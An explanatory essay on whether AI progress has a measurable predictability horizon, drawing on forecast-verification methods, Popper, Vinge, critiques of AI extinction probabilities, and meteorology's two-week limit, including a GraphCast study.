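# Is there a measurable predictability horizon for AI progress?

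## What is a predictability horizon, and how is one measured?

A predictability horizon is how far ahead forecasts of a quantity are still more accurate than a simple rule that needs no insight, such as assuming the long-run average. Nearly all forecasts get worse as they reach further ahead. Meteorologists and economists have measured how quickly this happens, and for several quantities they can identify the point at which forecasts stop doing better than the simple rule. Whether artificial intelligence (AI) has such a horizon matters in practice because governments and companies plan for it years ahead, and a common objection is that the field changes too fast for such plans to have any sound basis.

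A forecast's lead time is the time between making it and the date it is about. Forecasts made in December 2026 about AI at the end of 2027, 2031 and 2046 have lead times of one, five and twenty years. People make forecasts with very different lead times. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), researchers gathered monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would account for 7% of US electricity use and assist in 18% of US work hours, about seven and four times the respective levels at the time. A later round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), included questions on near-term benchmark results, the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and AI's overall impact on society by 2040. Questions about later dates tend to be broader, which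 makes it hard to compare accuracy across lead times. A fair measurement keeps the question the same and changes only the lead time.

One benchmark in that survey has a confusingly similar name. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. It measures the model's ability, not how far ahead anyone can forecast.

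### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of error for forecasts of a number is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the forecasts and the outcomes. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives a sample of ten daily temperature forecasts with a mean squared error of 10. That would be poor in a place where the temperature hardly changes, but the observed temperatures in this sample ranged from −1°C to 24°C. Forecasting 14°C every day, the long-run average the group assumes for the site, would have given a mean squared error of about 51.

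That constant forecast is a baseline. A forecast's skill is the fraction by which its error is smaller than the baseline's, which here is 1 − 10/51, or about 0.80. Another common baseline predicts that each day's temperature will be the same as the previous day's. Against that baseline, the same forecasts have a skill of 0.74 on the nine days where the comparison is possible. For a quantity that grows, the natural baseline is often a continuation of its past trend.

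Forecasts of events are given as probabilities, so they need a different score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. *A Brief on Brier Scores*, from the University of Virginia Library, gives the example of a forecaster who assigns 92% to something that happens and 34% to something that does not. The squared differences are 0.0064 and 0.1156, which average to a score of 0.061. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

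The score comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), written at the US Weather Bureau. The original score added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2, double the modern scale. The paper's ten sample rain forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, which gives the sample forecasts a skill of about 0.55 on either scale. Brier also saw a difficulty with this comparison, since nobody could have known the 30% beforehand. A forecaster relying on past records might have said 20% each time and scored 0.44. The difference is trivial for rain, but it can be large in a young field, where the best simple rule may be obvious only in hindsight.

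Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely will occur. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, Brier found that rain followed only half of those that put the chance at 80% or more, so these forecasts were poorly calibrated. However, a forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency is perfectly calibrated but has no skill. Something close to this happens in practice. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) examines inflation forecasts for which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia publishes error statistics. The forecasters made no systematic mistakes, and their forecasts for the current quarter accounted for almost 70% of the variation in inflation. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the share dropped to virtually zero.

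### From skill to a horizon

Writing h for the lead time and MSE for the mean squared error, skill at each lead time is

S(h) = 1 − MSE(h) / MSE(baseline)

A perfect forecast has a skill, S(h), of 1. A forecast with a skill of 0 is no more accurate than the baseline, and one with negative skill is less accurate. The predictability horizon is the lead time h at which S(h) falls to 0, or at which the error exceeds a stated tolerance.

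Suppose a variable fluctuates around a fixed average, keeping 80% of its departure from that average each quarter while unpredictable shocks add to or subtract from it. If the variable is now 10 points above average, the best forecast is 8 points above for the next quarter and 6.4 for the one after. Forecast skill, the share of the variance that can be predicted, depends on the square of the departure, so it shrinks by a factor of 0.64 (0.8 squared) each quarter. After h quarters, skill is 0.64 to the power h. For a variable that keeps 90% of its departure, the quarterly factor is 0.81.

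| Lead time (quarters) | Skill at 80% persistence | Skill at 90% persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 81% |
| 2 | 41% | 66% |
| 4 | 17% | 43% |
| 7 | 4% | 23% |
| 15 | 0.1% | 4% |

In this idealised case skill never quite reaches zero, so measuring a horizon requires choosing a cut-off. If the cut-off is 5%, skill first falls below it in the seventh quarter for the variable with 80% persistence and in the fifteenth for the one with 90%, so a modest difference in persistence more than doubles the horizon.

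The economist John Galbraith worked out the general version in *Content Horizons for Forecasts of Economic Time Series* (1999), which accounts for forecasters having to estimate the persistence from a limited record. In his simulations with 400 observations, the last period with at least 5% skill was the sixth for a persistence of 0.8, as in the simple formula, and the first for a persistence of 0.4. With short records, the fitted model can do slightly worse than the plain average at long lead times, because the errors in its estimates outweigh the little information that remains. On real data, his method gave a horizon of about two quarters for growth in gross domestic product.

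A horizon depends on the quantity, the baseline, the tolerance and the forecaster, and a figure is hard to interpret if any of the four is unstated. The quantity matters even within one physical system. *The Ecological Forecast Horizon Revisited* (Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues, 2024) tested a machine-learning model of soil temperature against an older physical model. The machine-learning model, which started from fresh observations, kept its advantage for 12 hours at the surface, nearly two days just below it and four days further down, where temperature changes slowly.

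Researchers also measure predictability horizons against different baselines. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026), a study of air pollution, defines the horizon as the longest lead time with positive skill against a no-change forecast. It tests forecasts only up to seven days ahead, so a horizon of seven days could mean seven days or longer. *Hierarchy of extreme-event predictability in turbulence revealed by machine learning* (2026) uses the long-term distribution of outcomes as its baseline and gives each extreme event its own horizon, so the two papers' horizons are not interchangeable.

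Wesselkamp and colleagues also studied a model of forest growth, which shows how the tolerance affects the horizon. They first counted a forecast as failed once it put a stand of trees in the wrong productivity class, and the average horizon for Norway spruce was about 35 years into the simulation. When they allowed an error of two classes, the horizon for three of the five species extended to the end of the simulated period.

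*Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) explains why a horizon depends on the forecaster as well as the quantity being forecast. At any lead time, the information the forecaster has limits how much a forecast can improve on the baseline. More data can extend the horizon, and a model that uses its data poorly will shorten it.

When the record is too short to show the crossing point, an analyst has to extrapolate to it, and the estimate can depend far more on the type of curve fitted than on how good the forecasters are. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous writer niplav used tens of thousands of predictions from the forecasting site Metaculus to estimate when forecasts become no better than chance. With all the forecasts pooled, one type of curve gave an estimate of 3.6 years and another gave one day.

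### Quantities that keep growing

Everything so far assumes that the variable has an average to return to. If persistence in the example rises to 95%, skill stays above 5% until the thirtieth quarter. At 100%, the variable becomes a random walk, in which each value is the last one plus a new shock. Nothing pulls it back toward an average, so the error of the "long-run average" has no fixed size to divide by.

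Most measures of AI are even further from the textbook case, because they grow year after year. Both their past average and their current value are always far too low as forecasts. Anyone who noticed the growth would beat both baselines at every lead time, so the formula would return an infinite horizon even for forecasts that were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

Economists have two ways around this problem, but neither fully settles the question for AI. Galbraith and Tkacz (2007), in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, converted growing series into growth rates, which have a reasonably stable average. They point out that the resulting horizon applies to the growth rate over the chosen period, and that monthly and annual inflation behave differently even though both come from the same price index. More importantly, a short horizon for the growth rate does not imply a short one for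 the level. A forecaster who can't tell which of the next ten years will have high growth may still come close to the level at the end of the decade by compounding the average rate.

The other approach compares a forecast with a longer-range forecast of the same series. Diebold and Kilian's *Measuring Predictability* proposed this measure, which works for series without a fixed average. For a random walk, predictability at lead time j relative to a longer lead time k is 1 − j/k. If k is 40 quarters, the measure is 97.5% at one quarter, 50% at twenty and zero at forty. It describes the decline well enough, but it cannot locate a horizon because it always reaches zero at k, which the analyst chooses.

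The horizon can be measured by fixing a tolerance in advance and finding the lead time at which the forecast error exceeds it. A factor of two in either direction is a reasonable tolerance for a quantity that grows exponentially. Suppose a forecaster expects a measure to triple every year, but it quadruples. The forecast is too low by a factor of 1.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 2.4 after three, so it exceeds the tolerance after about two years and five months. With a tolerance of a factor of ten, the horizon would be eight years. A trend baseline is still useful for checking whether the forecaster improved on extending the past trend, but a forecast can beat the baseline and still be too inaccurate to use, or fail to beat it and be accurate enough.

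Either test needs many forecast errors at each lead time, and waiting twenty years to collect them is impractical. Researchers usually use hindcasts instead, which are forecasts for past dates made using only earlier data. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used hindcasts to test six proposed laws of falling costs on 62 technologies. Even careful hindcasting can't fully remove the influence of hindsight, because whoever picks the laws to test already knows roughly what happened.

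People tend to confuse errors in forecasting a level ("How good will AI be in 2030?") with errors in forecasting a date ("When will AI reach this level?"). When a measure grows exponentially, the same mistake about its growth rate can look severe in a level forecast and mild in a date forecast. The same forecaster, who expected the measure to triple each year when it actually quadrupled, would predict that it reaches 100 times its present value in 4.2 years. It actually takes 3.3 years, so the date is wrong by about ten months. But by the forecast date the measure has reached 334 times its starting value, so the level forecast is too low by a factor of more than three.

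If a forecast of a quantity's level is off by some factor, the equivalent date error is the time the quantity takes to grow by that factor. An error of a factor of two is equivalent to about seven years if the quantity grows 10% a year, but only six months if it quadruples every year. The faster the growth, the larger the level error that corresponds to a given date error, so a claim that forecasters "got AI badly wrong" needs to specify whether they were forecasting a level or a date.

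Many of the most discussed AI forecasts concern a single event, and such a forecast can score well even if the forecaster was wrong about the date by years. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. If a solution came at any time before the deadline, that forecast would get a Brier score of 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. The score would be the same whether the solution came within a year of the forecast or in 2039, so an expert who thought the late 2030s most likely could be wrong by a decade without getting a worse score. Date errors are even harder to measure for events that have not happened yet, because once the forecast date has passed, only the minimum error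 is known.

### Intrinsic and practical limits

A forecast loses skill either because current data and methods can't extend it further, which is a practical limit, or because the system itself can't be predicted any further ahead, which is an intrinsic limit. *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* (2023) quotes the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who treated the performance of working forecasts as a lower bound on predictability and the instability of the atmosphere as the source of an upper bound. The conventional upper bound for weather is about two weeks, though *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) disputes it.

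Researchers can measure a practical limit directly by comparing forecasts with outcomes, but they have to infer an intrinsic limit, usually by assuming that a model is perfect. They run the model many times from slightly different starting points and see how long the runs stay closer together than states picked at random. Wesselkamp and colleagues did this with a simulated pair of competing populations and found limits of 25 and 27 generations. These limits are exact for the model but apply to real populations only as far as the model resembles them, so changing the model can shift a supposedly intrinsic limit.

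Nobody has a model of AI progress good enough for that exercise, so any horizon measured from past AI forecasts is a practical one. Because a short horizon may result from too little data, poor methods or forecasters tracking the wrong variable, it cannot establish that longer forecasts are impossible.

A forecast with zero skill can still be informative, because skill measures only the improvement over a baseline, and the baseline may itself be informative. *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) states formally that where little predictive information remains, the best possible forecast is barely better than the baseline. For example, no meteorologist can improve on the long-run average for Rome on a particular day next July, but that average is enough to rule out snow.

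## Why might rapid change make long-range AI forecasts worthless?

A record of bad AI forecasts could reflect only thin data and poor methods. Some sceptics make the stronger claim that the subject itself is unpredictable, whoever is forecasting. The philosopher Karl Popper argued this about all human knowledge in the 1950s, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued it about superhuman intelligence in 1993. More recent critics of actual AI forecasts raise narrower, more practical objections.

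### Popper and the growth of knowledge

Popper's target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was the belief that history follows laws or trends from which a scholar can work out its future course. He condensed his refutation into five steps, which McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, takes from the book's preface:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
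2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.
4. A theoretical history, comparable to theoretical physics, is therefore impossible.
5. Historicism needs such a theory, so it collapses.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper argued informally that if knowledge grows, people cannot know today what they will learn only tomorrow. Anyone who could predict the full content of a discovery would already have made it. Popper found this convincing but did not consider it a proof, and he said he had also produced a formal proof. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on the preface, quotes the formal proof's conclusion that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

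McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what later generations would learn about growing food and limiting births. The argument looks even stronger for AI, because progress in AI consists largely of new knowledge, which is only one of many influences on something like the price of wheat.

However, step 3 does not follow for every kind of prediction. An insurer can predict how many of its customers will crash next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, a forecaster might correctly predict that the cost of a computation will halve in three years without being able to describe any of the inventions responsible. Popper conceded that he had not ruled out every social prediction, and gave the example of economic theories, which can predict that certain developments will occur under certain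 conditions.

Whether a total is easier to predict than its parts depends on how many discoveries contribute and whether they are independent. Suppose a decade of progress is the sum of 100 discoveries of equal expected size, and the typical error in forecasting each one is as large as its expected contribution. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the error for the total is only 10%. If one discovery accounts for half of the expected total, the error rises to about 50%. It is also about 50% if all 100 are the same size but their errors have a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because a fall in funding would slow all of them. So Popper's argument is a problem for forecasts of totals that depend on one breakthrough or a shared cause, but we can't determine by logic how common those totals are.

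Malthus forecast a total and was still wrong, because he treated the knowledge of his day as nearly fixed. Forecasters who extrapolate the growth of knowledge make a different assumption, and only the record of such forecasts can show how often they are right.

Popper's argument also applies equally to tomorrow's discoveries and to those of 2076, so it cannot place a predictability horizon at one year or at thirty. McDonough suggests that economists might predict the effect of a precisely specified stimulus over the next few years, but not ten years out, and certainly not fifty. These rough figures rest on Popper's separate view that societies behave more like clouds than clocks, which is an empirical claim and needs evidence.

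### Vinge's wall

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He expected it to make progress much faster, partly by designing still better intelligences. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection can test variations in the real world, while humans can test ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence would be an equally radical step. He called its arrival the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded". He wrote that science-fiction writers who extrapolated carefully had already run into "an opaque wall across the future".

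In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky called this view the "event horizon" school and distinguished it from two others that people often confuse with it. He described a modest core claim and a strong claim for each school.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates coming change | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely |
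| Event horizon | Smarter-than-human minds will make the future different in kind | Nobody less intelligent can predict anything about that future |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | The feedback runs away and quickly produces superintelligence |

Yudkowsky pointed out that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone who projects Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to 2099 assumes that smarter-than-human AI will not make the future unpredictable or speed up the trend.

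The event-horizon school's strong claim relies on an analogy with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. To predict Deep Blue's moves, a person would have to play at its level. But a weak player who cannot predict any of its moves can still be confident of losing to it. Popper's argument involves the same distinction between predicting details and predicting totals, but here the observer must also know the machine's goal, which in chess is set by the rules.

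Vinge later softened his position. In 1998 he replied to critics' comments that the economist Robin Hanson had collected, and described progress after superhuman intelligence as "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Hanson thought that minds with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge still felt that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he called this an intuition and admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson.

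In a mailing-list exchange, Hanson (1998) distinguished the singularity claim from the ordinary point that forecasting gets harder the further ahead one looks, whatever the dates. The singularity's defenders were making the much stronger claim that there is a special time S, and that any forecast made before S about a time after S faces an extra difficulty.

The wall is therefore at a fixed date rather than a fixed lead time. If S falls in January 2035, an eight-year forecast made in December 2026 stops short of the wall, while a three-month forecast made in December 2034 crosses it. An analyst who pools errors by lead time could miss the wall completely.

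Someone also has to forecast when S will come. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, basing this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. His case for unpredictability began with a trend forecast 12 to 37 years ahead. A sceptic who relies on that case cannot also hold that every long-range AI forecast is worthless. Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never happen, in which case he expected hardware progress to level off.

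If the arrival date of superhuman intelligence is uncertain, confidence in forecasts should fall gradually as they look further ahead, rather than all at once. Suppose a planner thinks superhuman intelligence has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Ordinary trend forecasts then have at least a 20% chance of relying on outdated models for 2030, and at least a 60% chance for 2040. The planner would have good reason to widen the range of forecasts for 2040, but little reason to ignore forecasts for 2030.

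Hanson came to think the real dispute was about timing. Most people accept that a billion years could bring changes beyond anyone's imagination, but Vinge expected such changes within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson thought Vinge was assuming that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. He objected that growth had accelerated greatly over 100,000 years even though brains got no faster, and that a century of much faster computers had not accelerated it much further.

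### Probabilities of catastrophe

The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more specific objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to governments relying on numerical estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that governments owe the public a justification for burdensome restrictions, so a forecaster must be able to persuade a sceptic that the estimate is sound. They consider the three ways of doing this and reject each one.

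Inductive estimates extrapolate from similar past cases, known as a reference class. For example, insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers. Choosing a different comparison group might change the estimate by 20%, but it would still be accurate enough for setting premiums. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps anyone judge whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that no reference class is perfect, including those used for car insurance, but they think the ones proposed for AI extinction are far worse.

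Deductive estimates come from a theory of how the event would happen. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. They use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin world agriculture. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such estimates much shakier than the asteroid physics, and the estimates don't address loss of control.

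That leaves estimates based on the forecaster's judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Among superforecasters, who have strong records on shorter-range questions, the median was 0.38% and the upper quartile was 1%. The AI experts' upper quartile was at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile.

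Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at forecasting elections carries over to forecasting extinction, so a good track record might not show policymakers whom to believe. They also argue that scoring rules barely penalise forecasters who exaggerate tiny risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always states the true probability, while another does the same but never goes below 1%. The two answer separate sets of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each would need to answer about a trillion questions for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

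The trillion figure depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answer the same questions, their scores differ only when the true probability is below 1%, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough. If every question is about an event that rare, about 1,000 are enough. Exaggeration can therefore be detected wherever there are many comparable rare events. The objection still holds for extinction by AI, but mainly because there is no reference class.

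Narayanan and Kapoor do not extend their argument to all AI forecasting. They call forecasting milestones, such as benchmark scores and economic effects, "more achievable and meaningful", because forecasters can build up a relevant record. With these forecasts, they worry about what the questions mean. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number. But the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams, so they thought policymakers could learn very little from the forecast.

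Narayanan and Kapoor also make long-range forecasts. *Lab vs. Life* quotes their prediction that AI's transformative economic and social effects will take decades. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), written jointly with the *AI 2027* team, looks for points of agreement between their view and that team's scenario of much faster change. Kapoor and colleagues expected existing benchmarks to saturate by 2028, but AI to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029, unless strong artificial general intelligence (AGI) came first. Narayanan and Kapoor evidently consider such forecasts of rates and dates worth making.

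### Obstacles for working forecasters

Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, lists difficulties from a practitioner's view. Forecasters improve by checking their predictions against outcomes, but long-range questions take years to resolve. Habits that work on short-range questions, such as expecting things to change slowly, may also mislead on longer ones. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. There is an 82% chance that a decade will pass without one, and a forecaster who said 0% every year will then score better than one who correctly said 2%.

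Many of the concepts are imprecise. Sempere's collaborator Misha Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of human-level AGI. Even computing power per dollar is ambiguous, because calculations can use 8, 16 or 64 bits, and a chipmaker may invest in a company that spends the money on its chips. Other questions, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, resolve too late for the answer to help. An alarming forecast can also change the outcome by prompting people to reduce the risk. McDonough similarly argues that Marx's writings showed capitalists which weaknesses to fix.

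Most of these are practical limits, which clearer questions and longer records could ease. Rapid change even helps with slow feedback, since forecasters soon learn the answer to a question about next year's benchmark scores. Sempere's most serious worry is that forecasters can only weigh the possibilities they have thought of, and that in AI the right one may not be among them. His example is the widespread failure to foresee the rise of large language models. This is a practical form of Popper's problem, and more careful scoring would not solve it. Sempere still does not recommend abandoning forecasts, because the alternatives, such as scenario planning or trusting pundits, may be worse.

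### Three checkable predictions

Past records cannot rule out a break like Vinge's before it happens. The common objection that AI changes too fast to forecast is easier to test, because it has three implications that we can check against the track records of existing technologies and forecasters.

If rapid change itself makes forecasting harder, faster-changing technologies should have disproportionately larger forecast errors. Some increase is expected even if fast growth rates are no harder to predict. Suppose one technology doubles in performance every eight years and another every two, but forecasters expect doubling times of ten years and two and a half years. After a decade, the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.19 for the slow technology and by a factor of 2 for the fast one. Yet both forecasts are two years behind, because the relative mistake about the growth rate is the same.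 Speed itself would be the problem only if the fast technology's error were larger than this, putting its forecasts further behind in years than those for the slow one.

If forecasting has a general limit of a few years, expert skill should vanish beyond it. Sempere quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who wrote in 2015 that the accuracy of experts in his research had declined toward chance five years out. But if their skill disappears quickly on some questions and lasts for decades on others, there is no such general limit.

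If unforeseeable breakthroughs or shared shocks dominate, averages should be no easier to forecast than details, because combining many outcomes will cancel very little of the error. Researchers can check this by comparing forecasts for a whole season with those for single days, or forecasts for an industry with those for individual firms, measuring each error relative to the quantity's usual variation. In the example of 100 discoveries, where the error for each discovery is 100%, the sceptic is right only if the error for the total is also close to 100%. An error near 10% would mean that most of the unpredictability was in the details.

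## How did meteorologists find a limit, and has it held?

Few fields have measured their predictability horizon as thoroughly as meteorology, where forecasters find out every day how well they did. Meteorology also produced the best-known claim of an intrinsic limit. Since the 1960s, most meteorologists have held that nobody will ever forecast day-to-day weather in detail much more than two weeks ahead, however good instruments and computers become. Forecasts have improved steadily without passing that limit, but research with AI weather models in 2026 reopened the question of how far ahead the limit is and what causes it.

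### Errors that double

Two nearly identical states of the atmosphere, following the same physical laws, eventually develop into completely different weather. Systems that behave this way are chaotic. No network of instruments can record the whole atmosphere exactly, so every forecast starts with a small error, which then grows by roughly the same factor each day. If λ is the growth rate, the time until the error reaches a stated tolerance is

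T = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error)

Suppose errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day, and a forecast starts with an error of 1% of the maximum. The maximum is the typical difference between two weather maps picked at random from the same season. The error reaches it after 6.6 doublings, so the forecast lasts about 13 days. Halving the initial error adds one doubling, or two days. For the forecast to last 33 days, the initial error would have to be a thousand times smaller.

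Real errors grow more slowly as they approach the maximum. Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, allowed for this by assuming that an error E grows according to dE/dt = aE − bE², which gives an S-shaped curve. With this equation, the error in the example reaches half its maximum after 13 days instead of the full maximum.

Lorenz measured how fast errors grow using forecasts that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had already stored. For each of 100 days in the winter of 1980–81, ECMWF had forecasts made one to ten days ahead. The one-day and two-day forecasts for a given date came from the same model with slightly different starting points, so he treated the gap between them as a small error. The gap between the two-day and three-day forecasts for the next date showed how much such an error grew in a day. The smallest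 gaps took 3.5 days to double, and a curve fitted to the data implied a doubling time of 2.4 days for very small errors.

Errors measured against the actual weather grew about twice as fast as these gaps. Much of the error therefore came from the model itself, and a better model could reduce it. Lorenz concluded that ten-day forecasts could become at least as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time.

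### Why better data eventually stops helping

The formula for T sets no limit by itself. Each halving of the initial error adds two days, so a sufficiently accurate start would allow a forecast of any length. In 1969 Lorenz argued that forecasts of the atmosphere do have a limit, however small the initial error. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* points out that his 1963 model of chaos could not have shown this, because it does not describe how motions of different sizes affect one another.

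The atmosphere contains motions of every size, from storm systems thousands of kilometres across down to thunderstorms and dust whirls. Errors in the smallest motions double in minutes or hours. They soon reach their maximum and begin to disturb slightly larger motions, which disturb larger ones still. A finer observing network removes the errors at one size, but errors from the next size down eventually spread up and replace them, and each further refinement delays this by less than the one before.

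Suppose errors in weather features 500 km across take four days to spoil the forecast of features twice that size. In one standard description of turbulence, this time is proportional to size to the power of two-thirds, so each halving of size cuts it to 63%. Errors at 250 km would then take 2.5 days to reach 500 km, and errors at 125 km would take 1.6 days to reach 250 km. Even if the halving continued forever, the times would add up to only 10.8 days. Perfect observations down to 125 km would provide 8.1 days, and perfect observations of everything smaller would add less than three.

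If every step took four days, the total would have no limit. Whether there is a limit depends on how the wind's energy is divided among motions of different sizes. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) explain in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* that the limit is finite if small motions hold enough of the energy, while a flow with much less energy at small scales might be predictable indefinitely. A 2014 paper, *The real butterfly effect*, uses that name only for the finite limit, to distinguish it from the ordinary sensitivity of chaotic systems.

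The main known weakness of the model behind Lorenz's argument, described in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that Lorenz used equations for two-dimensional flow while emphasising results for an energy distribution typical of three-dimensional turbulence. Durran and Gingrich (2014) raised a different doubt, which is that starting errors at the largest scales may often spoil a forecast before errors spread up from the smallest motions. In detailed simulations of two winter storms, the starting errors were largest at the largest scales.

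### Where the two weeks came from

The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's argument. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, a review of the 1960s studies, traces it to a 1966 report by a US panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney. Modellers ran global atmospheric models from slightly different starting points. Errors doubled in about five days in the model the panel considered most realistic, and the panel put the limit at "about two weeks in the winter and somewhat longer in the summer".

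Other estimates from the period were longer. In one set of runs in the report, predictability in the Northern Hemisphere took 19 to 29 days to disappear, depending on the form of the initial error. In UCAR's *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR*, a modeller recalls plotting a run for Charney in which the error levelled off after three to four weeks. Lorenz suggested "perhaps three weeks" in 1969 and was reluctant to name a maximum without a safety factor. *Exploring the Origin* compares the two-week limit to Moore's law, describing it as a reasonable extrapolation from early results that nobody has derived from fundamental physics.

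Zhang and colleagues tested the limit with far better models. They used ECMWF's operational model, which had a grid spacing of 9 km, and ran ten slightly different forecasts from each of six starting dates. With starting errors as large as those in real forecasts at the time, the runs differed as much as randomly chosen weather states after 10 to 12 days. With starting errors a tenth as large, this took 14 to 15 days. The tenfold reduction added three to five days, but it would have added between six and seven if errors had doubled steadily every two days.

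Zhang and colleagues fitted their results with an equation that adds one term to Lorenz's:

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the error as a share of its maximum, α is the growth rate of large-scale errors, and β is a constant supply of new error from small-scale motions. The table shows how much a small β changes the number of days until the error reaches half its maximum, using the same two-day doubling time as the earlier example.

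| Starting error (share of maximum) | No error from small scales | Small scales add 0.1% of the maximum a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.3 | 12.5 |
| 0.1% | 19.9 | 16.0 |
| 0.01% | 26.6 | 16.7 |
| None | No limit | 16.8 |

With β in the equation, even a forecast that starts with no error has a finite range, and the first reductions in starting error bring nearly all the benefit. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the starting error in their fitted equation to one part in ten billion, the curve was nearly the same as for a tenfold reduction.

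Strictly, these are limits of the models. The meteorologists Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the method, and Zhang's team answered them in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020). The two-week estimates also cover only large weather systems in the middle latitudes. In the same runs, the limit was under three days for features smaller than 200 km, under five days for those smaller than 400 km and under ten days for those smaller than 1,000 km.

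Operational forecasts have not yet reached the limit. Meteorologists usually call a forecast useful as long as its predicted departures from normal have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual ones. Zhang and colleagues report that, by this standard, ECMWF's forecasts were useful for about seven days in the late 1980s and about ten days thirty years later, a gain of one day per decade. That is close to what Lorenz had thought possible in 1982. Forecasts of hurricane tracks improved at a similar rate, and by 2016 the average error five days ahead in the Atlantic was smaller than the two-day error had been in 1990. At one day per decade, gaining the remaining four or five days would take until the 2060s.

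### The GraphCast challenge

P. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim of the University of Washington questioned the limit itself in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They used GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind that forecasts the weather in six-hour steps. For each starting time in 2020, they took the standard reconstruction of the atmosphere, ran a forecast from it and compared the forecast with the weather that followed. They then worked backwards through the network to find which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes and ran the forecast again. They repeated this hundreds of times, fitting two days of weather at first and then extending the period by three days at a time.

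Across 732 starting times, the adjustments cut the ten-day error by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of these starting times, the pair used more precise arithmetic and fitted up to 32 days of weather, and the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by the 0.6 standard. The adjustments were about as large as the errors in a typical analysis of the atmosphere, so the adjusted starting states are consistent with the observations.

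Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments depended on knowing the weather of the following weeks. The forecasts show only that some starting state makes GraphCast follow the real weather for about four weeks. The pair present the result as proof that such states exist and acknowledge that finding them in real time is an unsolved problem.

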